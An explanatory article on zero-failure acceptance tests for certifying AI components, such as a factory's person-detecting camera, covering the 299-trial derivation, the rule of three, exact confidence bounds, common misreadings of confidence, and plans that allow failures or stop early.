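# Zero-failure tests for certifying 99% reliability at 95% confidence in AI components

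## What the requirement states

A zero-failure test is an acceptance test that a product passes only if it completes a fixed number of trials without a failure. Engineers use it to support claims such as "at least 99% reliable, with 95% confidence", and that claim requires 299 trials. The method originated with manufactured parts, but developers and assessors now also apply it to AI components, which are learned parts of larger systems, such as an image detector, a content filter or a language model doing one defined job.

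A hypothetical factory has a cutting machine with a camera above its work area. A learned image detector monitors the camera's pictures and must stop the machine whenever a person enters. The factory's safety requirement is 99% reliability at 95% confidence, so before the detector goes into service, a safety engineer has someone walk into the work area 299 times and records whether the machine stops in time. The factory accepts the detector if the machine stops in time all 299 times and rejects it if there is even one failure.

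### Trials, failures and the operational profile

A *trial* is one test case, run once and scored pass or fail. For the camera, one trial is one entry. The engineer could instead have scored every frame. At 25 frames a second, a four-second entry yields 100 results, so three entries would have supplied the 299 required. But detecting 99% of frames is a different requirement from detecting 99% of entries, because a detector can miss several frames of an entry and still stop the machine in time. The engineer therefore has to decide what counts as a trial before the test begins. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) raises the same issue for chatbots. One prompt and its response may do as a trial for a narrow sorting task, but settling a billing dispute can take several turns, so the assessor must say where the task ends and how an abandoned conversation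 counts.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows how much the result depends on what counts as a trial. It tests language models that translate plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for describing engineered systems. When a trial is a single attempt, 309 of 604 cases (51.16%) passed the conformance check. When a trial is the whole loop of attempt, error message and revision, all 604 passed, from which the paper infers a success probability of at least 99.51% at 95% confidence. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the loop that a user would run.

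ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) defines a *failure* as a failure "to meet a well-defined requirement". For the camera, a failure might be that the blade is still moving when the person comes within reach. This definition of failure for the camera leaves out false alarms, so a detector that stopped the machine permanently would pass all 299 entries, and the factory would need a separate measure to detect the problem. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. It sets the software's threshold to flag every under-age face in the test set, then separately reports how many adults the software lets through without a manual check.

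*Reliability*, written R, is the probability that the component passes a trial drawn at random from its intended use. The failure probability is p = 1 − R. Drawing trials at random this way presupposes an *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the situations the component will meet, including how often people enter by day or at night, upright or crouching, in yellow vests or dark overalls. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes this notion from Musa's 1993 work on conventional software and defines a classifier's failure probability as an average over all possible inputs, weighted by each input's chance of coming next.

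The detector's reliability depends on the weights. Suppose it misses 0.2% of entries in daylight and 4% at night. In a factory where 90% of entries happen by day, p = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0058, so the detector is 99.4% reliable. If half the entries happen at night, p = 0.021, and the same detector is 97.9% reliable. This is why Zhao calls reliability a property of the user as well as of the software.

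### Independent trials

The mathematics of the test is that of tossing a coin. Take a bent coin that lands tails one time in ten. The tosses are *independent*: the result of one does not change the odds of another. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance of two heads in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance of ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Exactly one tail in ten tosses can come about in ten ways, since the tail may fall on any of the ten, and each way has probability 0.1 × 0.9⁹; together they make about 0.39. The general rule is the *binomial distribution*, which gives the probability of k failures in n trials:

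P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a zero-failure test, k = 0, so the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which is Rⁿ.

The bent coin also shows how a test with no failures can mislead. More than a third of the people who toss it ten times will see no tails, and some of them may conclude that it never lands tails.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, likewise describes testing a learned system as drawing a case from all possible cases, running it, applying the checks, and recording "passed" or "failed". Zhao points out a limit to the coin comparison. Anyone can see how a coin has landed, but deciding whether a model's answer was a failure may require reference labels or reviewers, and these can be wrong.

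### Why there are two percentages

The 99% is the reliability required of the detector, and the 95% describes how well the test screens out detectors that fall short of it. If a supplier ran many detectors with a true reliability just below 99% through the 299 entries, slightly under 5% would pass by luck, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. Worse detectors pass less often, and one with a reliability of 98% passes about once in 420 attempts. The test therefore limits the risk of *false acceptance*, in which a component passes despite falling short of the required reliability, to 5%. *Confidence*, written C, is one minus that limit, and 299 is the smallest number of trials that keeps the risk at or below 5%. ASTM writes the whole requirement as "R99C95".

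Neither number is of much use alone. Without a confidence level, someone might claim 99% reliability after five clean entries, which a detector that misses one person in five would achieve about a third of the time. A confidence level also needs a stated reliability, since ten clean entries are enough for 95% confidence that the detector is at least 74% reliable. The two numbers can be set independently. For example, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) sets a target for a component that recognises stop signs of dangerous failures on at most 0.2% of them, at 99.99% confidence.

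The 95% confidence figure comes from assuming a reliability and calculating how probable a clean result would be. It is not the probability that a detector with a clean result is at least 99% reliable, although Ivrissimtzis and colleagues' definition of confidence, as a lower bound on the probability that the reliability statement is correct, implies that it is. Calculating that probability also requires a prior view of how good such detectors tend to be. For example, all the detectors from the supplier above that pass have a clean result at 95% confidence, even though they are all less than 99% reliable.

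### A score of 99% is weaker

Now suppose the engineer had run 300 entries and the machine had stopped on 297 of them, for a benchmark score of 99%. That score is a good estimate of the detector's reliability, but it doesn't demonstrate a reliability of at least 99%, because a worse detector could easily have produced it. A detector whose true reliability is 98%, with twice the permitted failure rate, scores 297 or better about 15% of the time. If a factory accepted detectors on 297 out of 300, one just short of 99% reliability would pass about 65% of the time. The same detector would pass the zero-failure test less than 5% of the time.

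Passing 297 out of 300 trials demonstrates, at 95% confidence, a reliability of at least 97.4%. In a similar example from ASTM, three failures among 250 units give a score of 98.8% and demonstrate a reliability of at least 96.9%. The demonstrated minimum is below the observed score, and for a given score the gap shrinks as the number of trials grows. There is a gap even with no failures. The camera that passed all 299 trials has a score of 100% and a demonstrated minimum of 99%.

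Benchmarks also differ from acceptance tests in how their questions are chosen, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Their compilers often deliberately choose hard questions to expose weaknesses or tell models apart. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to support a decision to accept, and illustrates the difference with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed there each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of faults found, or of hard questions missed, is therefore a poor guide to how often the product will fail in use, unless something connects the test cases to the operational profile.

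### Where the practice comes from

The requirement's oldest origin is in manufacturing, where engineers at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s wanted to judge whole lots of product from a sample. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect the buyer from defective lots at the least inspection expense. The American Society for Quality's short biography *Harold F. Dodge* credits Dodge and his colleagues with the basic concepts of this *acceptance sampling*, including the consumer's risk, or probability of false acceptance, and the producer's risk, or probability of rejecting a product that is good enough. During the Second World War, Dodge helped draw up sampling tables for Army Ordnance. Each sampling plan has an acceptance number, the number of defective items allowed in the sample, and in a zero-failure test that number is zero. The aerospace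 standard AS9138, issued in 2018, uses zero-failure plans. According to Chirico (2018), their use is presented in the standard as shifting the focus from the producer's risk to the consumer's.

Reliability engineers also call this test a *success run*. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (Luko, 1997) defines it as a series of n independent tests without failure and reviews how n, reliability and confidence depend on one another. *Deriving the Success Run Theorem* (Jose, 2023) gives two commonly used smaller versions, which require 22 samples without a failure for 90% reliability at 90% confidence, and 59 for 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

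Doctors use the same arithmetic in reverse, because they usually cannot choose n. A surgeon who has operated on n patients without seeing a certain complication wants to know how common it might still be. The *rule of three* puts the upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n. For 300 patients that is 1%, as in the camera test. An article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983 made the rule well known, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons as "Hanley's simple formula", for n above 30. The rule is older than the 1983 article, though. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds it in the medical literature from 1975 and calls its origin unknown.

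### Why engineers carried it over to learned components

If a conventional program for stopping a machine fails a test case, an engineer can find the faulty line of code, correct it and run the test again. A learned detector can't be corrected this way. As Wiesbrock explains, training has adjusted a multitude of parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows, so a misread picture does not reveal which part of the network to fix. Some errors will always remain, but a single error does not prove the system unfit, and the buyer may be well satisfied if it goes wrong once in 10,000 cases. It therefore makes sense for the buyer to ask how often the system fails, which is a statistical question.

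This was a small change, since software engineers had long assessed ordinary programs this way. Even a program that always gives the same output for the same input is uncertain to the assessor, who does not know which inputs trigger its remaining faults or, as Zhao adds, which inputs will occur in use.

The ban on failures applies only to the 299 trials. The reliability claim allows a failure rate of up to one in every hundred entries for as long as the camera is in service.

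Nothing in the arithmetic depends on what is inside the component. It does depend on the following assumptions:

- The test cases follow the operational profile.
- The trials are independent.
- The scoring is correct.
- The component and its conditions of use stay as they were during the test.
- The engineer fixed the unit of trial, the definition of failure and the number of trials beforehand.

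## Why 299 test cases are needed

If those five assumptions hold, the number of trials follows from the two percentages by a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the number

A detector with reliability R passes n independent entries in a row with probability Rⁿ. The factory wants a test long enough that a detector short of the required reliability has at most a 1 − C chance of getting through, which here is 5%. Nobody knows in advance how far short a bad detector falls, but the engineer doesn't need to know. Rⁿ rises with R, so of all the detectors at 99% or below, the one at exactly 99% has the best chance of passing. If its chance is no more than 5%, the chance of every worse detector is smaller still. The engineer can therefore put the required reliability in place of R and look for the smallest n that satisfies

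Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is below one, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the camera, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005, and dividing the first by the second gives 298.07. The engineer needs 299 trials, because the probability of 298 trials without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.05004, slightly above 0.05, and one more trial lowers it to 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

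*Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) gives the same formula for heart-valve components, where a trial is one component put through an entire fatigue test and a failure is a fracture. Statisticians describe such a test as a hypothesis test. In *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019), the null hypothesis is that the reliability equals the target and the alternative is that it is higher. Passing the test then means rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% significance level.

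The formula does not require all the entries to be equally difficult. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use it to size their tests of age-estimation software but call it only a rule of thumb, partly because it assumes the same failure probability for every face, and real algorithms fail more often on some faces than on others. They are more cautious here than they need to be. If the engineer draws each case at random from the operational profile, every trial has the same failure probability before the draw, which is the average over easy and hard cases. If the engineer instead fixes the mix, at say 150 entries by day and 149 by night, a clean result is slightly less likely than the formula implies, so the formula errs on the safe side, provided that the mix matches the one in use. For example, a detector that misses 0.2% of entries by day and 4% by night would pass that test with probability 0.0017,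 whereas the formula gives 0.0018 for its average reliability.

### Other levels of reliability and confidence

The formula gives the following numbers of trials, all of which the component must pass.

| Required reliability | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
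| 99.99% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Going down a column is far more expensive than going along a row. For a reliability close to one, ln(R) is almost exactly −p, as with ln(0.99) = −0.01005 and p = 0.01, so the formula becomes

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the allowed failure probability by ten and so multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. If a person walks into the work area once a minute, 299 trials take about five hours. Testing for 99.99% reliability at that rate would take more than twelve 40-hour weeks.

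The number of trials required grows only logarithmically as the accepted risk of false acceptance falls. A detector with a reliability of exactly 99% has about a 10% chance of passing 230 trials without a failure. Its chance of passing another 229 is also about 10%, so its chance of passing all 459 is about 1%. A further 229 would reduce this to 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in the risk of false acceptance therefore adds about 229 trials, however low the risk already is. This makes the previous section's target for stop signs, at most 0.2% dangerous failures at 99.99% confidence, less demanding than it sounds. It requires 4,601 trials without a failure, about three times the 1,497 needed for 95% confidence, and the risk of false acceptance is 500 times smaller.

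After n trials with no failures, the confidence that reliability is at least R is 1 − Rⁿ. This is a special case of the general formula in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023). The camera's 299 clean entries therefore support several claims: at least 98.5% reliability at 98.9% confidence, at least 99% at 95%, at least 99.5% at 78%, or at least 99.9% at 26%. All of these describe the same evidence, so a supplier who advertises the highest reliability has not done more testing. Joshi suggests quoting the value at which reliability and confidence are equal, which is 90.1% for 22 clean trials. He also adjusts the calculation for cases where a manufacturer will make only a few more items. The factory's camera will monitor thousands more entries, so the ordinary formula applies.

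### The rule of three

Often the number of trials is already settled, and an assessor wants to know how high the failure probability could still be after a clean result. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three that surgeons use. The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. The numerator is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

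Both approximations raise the result, so the rule never understates the bound. After 10 trials without a failure, it gives 30% instead of the exact 25.9%. After 30 it gives 10% instead of 9.5%, and after 100 the two differ by only 0.05 percentage points. Because of this rule, people often quote 300 trials for a 99% requirement, although the exact calculation gives 299.

The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group. For the camera, if a tenth of all entries happen at night, a random sample of 299 will contain about 30 night entries. If all of them go well, the upper bound on the failure rate at night is 3/30, or 10%. A test with no failures can therefore demonstrate 99% reliability overall without ruling out that the detector misses one person in ten at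 night. A factory that wants to demonstrate 99% reliability for the night shift needs 299 night entries.

### The exact bound behind the rule

The rule of three approximates a special case of the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which works for any number of failures. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published charts from which a reader could find the limits for a proportion or plan the size of a sample. Their method rests on the binomial distribution itself, with no approximation. Suppose a component fails x times in n trials. The upper bound p_U is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly 1 − C:

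P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(x failures) = 1 − C

For most values of x a computer has to solve this equation by trial and error. But when x = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − p_U)ⁿ, and the solution is

p_U = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.997% after 299 trials without a failure and 1.0002% after 298. It comes from the same equation as the sample size, solved for the failure rate p instead of the number of trials n. Accepting the detector after 299 trials without a failure is therefore the same as accepting it because the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 1%.

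Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical studies and use it to plan one. Up to 31% of patients who receive a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer irreversible hearing loss, and researchers want to find additional treatments that prevent it. If seven patients receive such a treatment and none loses hearing, the upper bound at 90% confidence is 28%, which is below 31%. With six patients, it would be 32%. Carter and Woolson accept the lower confidence level because a treatment that passes by luck will still face a proper clinical trial. Similarly, 90% confidence may be enough to decide which of several AI detectors deserves further testing, but once the camera is guarding the machine, the factory has no later trial to catch a mistake.

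The exact bound has a one-sided and a two-sided version, which are easy to confuse. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version to bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They want a lower limit as well as an upper one, so they divide the permitted error equally between the two. At 95% confidence, that leaves 2.5% for each, and the upper bound after n trials without a failure becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/n). With 299 failure-free trials, this bound is 1.23%, and it takes 368 to reach 1%. Both versions are valid, but the one-sided bound is the right one for an acceptance test, because a factory loses nothing if the camera turns out better than claimed. An assessor who sees a "95% interval" in a test report should check which version it is.

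### Why the usual error bar disappears

Most error bars on benchmark scores come from a different formula. If a component fails a proportion p̂ of n trials, the standard 95% interval for its failure probability is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve (the normal distribution). The square root is the *standard error*, an estimate of how much p̂ would vary from one sample to the next. With no failures, p̂ = 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval contains only 0, which would mean the camera can never fail.

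The formula estimates the variation between samples from the variation within a single sample. When every trial has the same result, that estimate is zero, so the confidence interval has zero width no matter how many trials are run.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated confidence intervals using the central limit theorem (CLT) for a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. Some models' intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond 100%. They also simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy. At 100 questions per evaluation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

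The normal approximation is still unreliable with one failure. If the camera had missed one entry in 299, the approximation would give an interval from −0.3% to 0.99%. The lower end is impossible, and the factory could use the upper end to claim a failure rate below 1%. The exact one-sided upper bound for the same result is about 1.6%.

Wiesbrock runs into the same difficulty when planning tests of obstacle detectors for trains. His first formula makes the required number of trials proportional to the observed failure rate, so it gives zero trials when no failures are observed. His second formula avoids this by replacing the observed rate with an assumed rate of half the permitted one. For a 1% limit, with the probability of each kind of wrong decision held to 5%, it gives about 3,130 trials, but for a test plan that allows failures.

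Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the standard interval with a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate failure probability, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point when p̂ is zero. They prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which is usually wider than necessary.

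The Wilson interval is a sensible choice for benchmark scores, but a factory should not use it for acceptance testing. Its one-sided 95% bound falls to 1% after only 268 clean trials, and a detector just short of 99% reliability would pass that many trials 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% the requirement allows. In their simulations of single models, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100% and counted how often the intervals were right overall, whereas an acceptance test has to limit the risk for a borderline component in particular. An exact interval limits that risk whatever the true value is, and according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. Exact intervals are usually wider, but the extra width is very small in a zero-failure test. With 299 trials,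 the risk of accepting the borderline detector is 4.95%, just under the 5% limit.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the factory's rule for accepting detectors, which accepts a detector that is 99% reliable or worse at most 5% of the time. Clopper and Pearson similarly defined their confidence coefficient as the percentage of repeated samples in which the stated limits are correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that such percentages hold only when the method is applied validly. The 5% therefore covers only bad luck in the draw of test cases, not the chance that the cases were unlike real use or that someone scored them wrongly.

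People often get this wrong, even with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of these studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and the more experienced did no better. The questionnaire was perhaps too strict, since it counted as false even the statement that "we can be 95% confident" the value lies in the interval, and other researchers have criticised its method. Yet in a Spanish replication, between half and four-fifths of first-year students believed each false statement.

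A clean result in a zero-failure test can be misread as meaning that the detector has a 95% probability of being at least 99% reliable. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues' definition of confidence implies this reading, and Joshi defines confidence in much the same way. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) traces the mistake to a confusion between what someone knows before seeing the data and what they know afterwards. Before the test, the engineer can say that a detector that is exactly 99% reliable has a 5% chance of passing. After a clean result, the detector either is at least 99% reliable or is not, and the 5% is not the probability of either.

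A test can meet the definition of 95% confidence without providing any evidence of reliability. Suppose the factory never runs the camera and instead draws one of twenty tickets for each detector, only one of which is marked "accept". A bad detector is accepted 5% of the time, so by the definition this lottery has 95% confidence. But an accepted detector is no more likely to be reliable than a rejected one. Passing 299 cases without a failure is evidence of reliability because good detectors do it far more often than bad ones. A detector with 99.99% reliability passes 97% of the time.

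Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether a particular calculated interval contains the true value with the stated probability. His answer, quoted by Morey and colleagues, was "obviously in the negative." He intended the intervals to guide action with a known long-run error rate, not to measure belief. Morey and colleagues consider this a reason against using confidence intervals in science, where researchers want to know what to believe about a particular case. The objection has less force in a factory, which has to accept or reject each detector and can reasonably want a rule that seldom lets bad ones through. It becomes serious again if the factory buys only one detector and wants to know whether that one is reliable.

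The second misreading is that the detector's reliability *is* 99%, when the clean result only supports 99% as a minimum. A detector that was exactly 99% reliable would be expected to fail about three times in 299 entries, so a clean result suggests a higher figure, though it cannot establish one. Using a bound as an estimate can also mislead in drug regulation. When a side effect is discovered only after a medicine goes on sale, regulatory guidance favours using the rule of three to classify its frequency. The review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. For example, if the trials had 300 patients, the label could give a frequency of one in 100 for a reaction that affects one person in 100,000.

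The share of accepted detectors that are at least 99% reliable depends on what the suppliers submit, so it need not be 95%. If every submitted detector is 99.5% reliable, all the accepted ones comply, whereas none did from the supplier in the previous section, whose detectors all fell just short of 99%. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* sets out the classical definition of the consumer's risk as the probability that a component passes, given that its reliability is at a stated unacceptable level. Because this probability assumes a bad component, it doesn't give the share of accepted components that are good.

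## Why no failure is allowed, and what that costs

If the camera misses one person in the 299 entries, it scores 99.7%, above the required 99%. The factory still rejects it, because a detector that is exactly 99% reliable could easily do as well. Such a detector gets through all 299 entries without a failure 4.95% of the time, and it has exactly one failure with probability 299 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁸, or 14.96%. If the factory also accepted detectors with one failure, this detector would pass almost 20% of the time. One failure in 299 trials therefore supports 99% reliability at only 80% confidence, which is consistent with the upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure rate calculated earlier for this result. Two failures reduce the confidence in 99% reliability to 58%, and three reduce it to 35%.

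The test allows no failures because this keeps the sample as small as possible, not because anyone believes the detector is perfect. A factory willing to run more entries can allow some failures and still make the same claim.

Regulators sometimes have a different reason for the ban. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility offered to show, at 99% confidence, that the software fails on at most one demand in a thousand, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. With one failure, 6,636 demands would have supported the same claim. But the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, whatever the statistics showed, so any failure would stop the test until the developers fixed its cause. This reason applies less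 to a learned detector, because its buyer accepts that some errors will remain.

### How often a good component fails the test

A detector with half the permitted failure rate is 99.5% reliable and passes with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so the factory rejects it almost four times in five. The chance of passing rises to 74% at 99.9% reliability and 97% at 99.99%. To have an even chance of passing, a detector must be 99.77% reliable. To pass 19 times in 20, it must be about 99.983% reliable, which is a failure rate about 1/58 of the limit.

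A component's chance of passing a zero-failure test depends on f, the ratio of its failure rate to the permitted rate. At 95% confidence, that chance is about 0.05^f. The 74% chance therefore applies to any component whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit, even when the requirement is 99.99% and the test takes 29,956 trials. At 99% confidence the formula becomes 0.01^f, so the test rejects more bad components but also more good ones. The same component then passes only 63% of the time.

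Buyers of safety-critical systems tend to accept the risk of rejecting a good system. Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that for ordinary goods both kinds of wrong decision cost money, so buyer and seller can weigh them against each other. When a failure can kill someone, the two losses are not comparable, and the contract specifies only the buyer's risk, which is the risk of accepting a bad system. But rejecting a good system can also make a factory less safe, for example if workers keep climbing over a barrier that the rejected detector would have replaced.

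### Plans that allow some failures

A test that permits x failures needs enough trials that a detector with exactly 99% reliability would have at most a 5% chance of failing x times or fewer. The smallest such number is calculated from the binomial sum behind the Clopper-Pearson bound. One permitted failure requires 473 trials, two require 628 and three require 773. Tal and colleagues tabulate these plans for up to ten permitted failures, and ten require 1,693 trials.

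These plans all support a claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence, but they differ in how well they separate good detectors from bad ones. The table shows the chance that a detector passes, given its true reliability.

| Plan | 98% reliable | 99% reliable | 99.5% reliable | 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures | 0.24% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 trials, up to 1 failure | 0.08% | 5% | 32% | 92% |
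| 628 trials, up to 2 failures | 0.03% | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 773 trials, up to 3 failures | 0.01% | 5% | 46% | 99% |

Under the larger plans, the 99.9% detector passes more often, and the 98% detector, which fails at twice the permitted rate, passes less often. Allowing three failures therefore does not make the test more lenient than allowing none, though a safety committee may think it does.

Allowing failures makes the test longer. The first permitted failure adds 174 trials, the second 155 and the tenth 125. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a different statistical method and also find that each additional failure requires considerably more testing. At one entry a minute, 773 trials take the factory about 13 hours, compared with five for 299. If a rejection would mean months of redevelopment, the eight extra hours are worthwhile.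 If each trial destroys a prototype, the factory will probably prefer the smaller test and accept the risk of rejecting a good detector.

Wiesbrock allows for failures in another way, accepting a component when its observed failure rate is below the limit by a margin chosen beforehand. A very large sample can allow many failures. Under the stop-sign target mentioned earlier, a sample of 100,000 images allows more than a hundred dangerous failures.

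The factory has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it begins with 299 trials and, after one failure, runs another 174 and applies the one-failure plan, it gives a borderline detector a second chance to pass. Tal and colleagues recommend this approach under the name Single Risk Sequential Testing, in which the tester accepts as soon as the results satisfy any of the plans. They state that the risk of false acceptance stays at the required 5%, but a borderline detector passes after 299 trials 5.0% of the time and after 473 trials another 2.6%, for a total of 7.6%. Adding the two-failure plan as a third chance raises the total to about 9.3%.

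The excess appears in their own simulation, which ran 100 test histories for systems with exactly the maximum permitted failure rate and allowed up to two failures. Their method accepted 11% of these systems, compared with 1% for the standard sequential method. It also accepted 47% of systems with half that failure rate, compared with 8%. They count this second result in the method's favour, but some of that advantage comes from accepting more systems at both failure rates.

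A factory can keep the second chance if it splits the 5% risk between the two stages. With 2.5% for each, it accepts a detector after 368 trials with no failures or after 555 trials with one failure, and the total risk stays below 5%.

### Predicting whether certification will succeed

A supplier who roughly knows the detector's reliability can estimate the chance of passing before booking the factory floor. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation to AI systems that release an output only when it seems trustworthy and otherwise abstain. They call the chance of obtaining a certificate its *availability*. To calculate it, an engineer finds the largest number of failures that a sample of n trials can contain and still meet the requirement, then works out the probability that a component with the assumed failure rate has no more failures than that.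 In 432 simulated settings, the predicted availability differed from the observed frequency by less than 0.001 on average.

They illustrate how many more examples a test needs when the true error rate is close to the allowed limit. If at most 10% of released outputs may be wrong, at 95% confidence, and the true rate is 5%, the developer needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of certification. Certifying fifty groups of users or tools at once takes 450 examples per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

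The same is true of the factory's requirement. A supplier with a 99.9% reliable detector who wants at least a 95% chance of passing can choose the plan with 628 trials. A supplier with a 99.5% reliable detector needs about 1,940 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed, for about an 80% chance of passing. If the detector is only just above 99% reliable, the supplier would probably do better to spend the money on improving it.

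The formula needs the true failure rate, which is what the test is meant to find out about. Priye and colleagues used predicted availability to decide how to merge groups, so that certificates would cover as much of the traffic as possible. Given the true error rates, their planning program covered 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple division into groups of similar size. With error rates estimated from data, the gain was 0.5 points, because the program favoured groupings that looked good by chance. When they built the candidate groupings on one part of the data and chose among them on another, the gain rose to 6 points.

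### Stopping before the last trial

A detector fails a zero-failure test at its first failure, so the engineer can stop there. Rejecting a bad detector therefore takes few entries. One that is 95% reliable fails after about 20 entries on average, and one that is 98% reliable fails after about 50. Even for a detector that is exactly 99% reliable, the test ends after only 95 entries on average. Stopping early doesn't change the chance of accepting a bad detector, because it never turns a rejection into a pass.

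Accepting the detector early because it has not yet failed raises the risk of a wrong acceptance. If the engineer accepts it after 200 entries without a failure, a detector with a true reliability of 99% passes 13% of the time. Any plan that allows acceptance after fewer than 299 trials, all without a failure, exceeds the 5% risk at that reliability.

A *sequential plan* lets the engineer check the results after every trial and accept as soon as the evidence is sufficient, with or without failures. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, explain the idea behind many such plans with a gambler who places a series of bets. Here the engineer is the gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the detector fails 1% of the time or more. Each successful trial multiplies the engineer's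 money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the game is fair, because the average factor is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, the engineer loses money on average.

In a fair or losing game of this kind, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%. The factory can therefore accept the detector whenever the engineer's money reaches 20 dollars, and the risk of false acceptance is at most 5% however often anyone looks at the results. Reaching 20 dollars takes 332 trials if none fails, or 587 if one does. A detector that is 99.9% reliable always gets there eventually, after about 445 trials on average. The zero-failure test is the same game, but the engineer stakes everything on every trial. Each success multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a single failure loses it all, so the engineer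 reaches 20 dollars after 299 trials without a failure.

The engineer must set the terms of the bet in advance, and they have to suit the detector. With the terms above, a bet on a detector that is 99.5% reliable tends to lose money because the factor applied after a failure is too severe. The factory also needs a point at which to give up, or it could keep testing a poor detector indefinitely. Giving up early means rejecting some good detectors, but it can't cause a bad one to be accepted.

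Statisticians call a guarantee *anytime-valid* if it holds no matter when the tester stops. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, describe a way to give any test with a fixed sample size this guarantee. After each observation, the tester calculates the probability that the full test would reject the null hypothesis if it were true, and may stop when this probability passes a threshold. The factory's null hypothesis is that the detector is too unreliable. In a plan with 1,693 trials, this method could save many trials if the detector is excellent, but it cannot shorten the zero-failure test of 299 trials.

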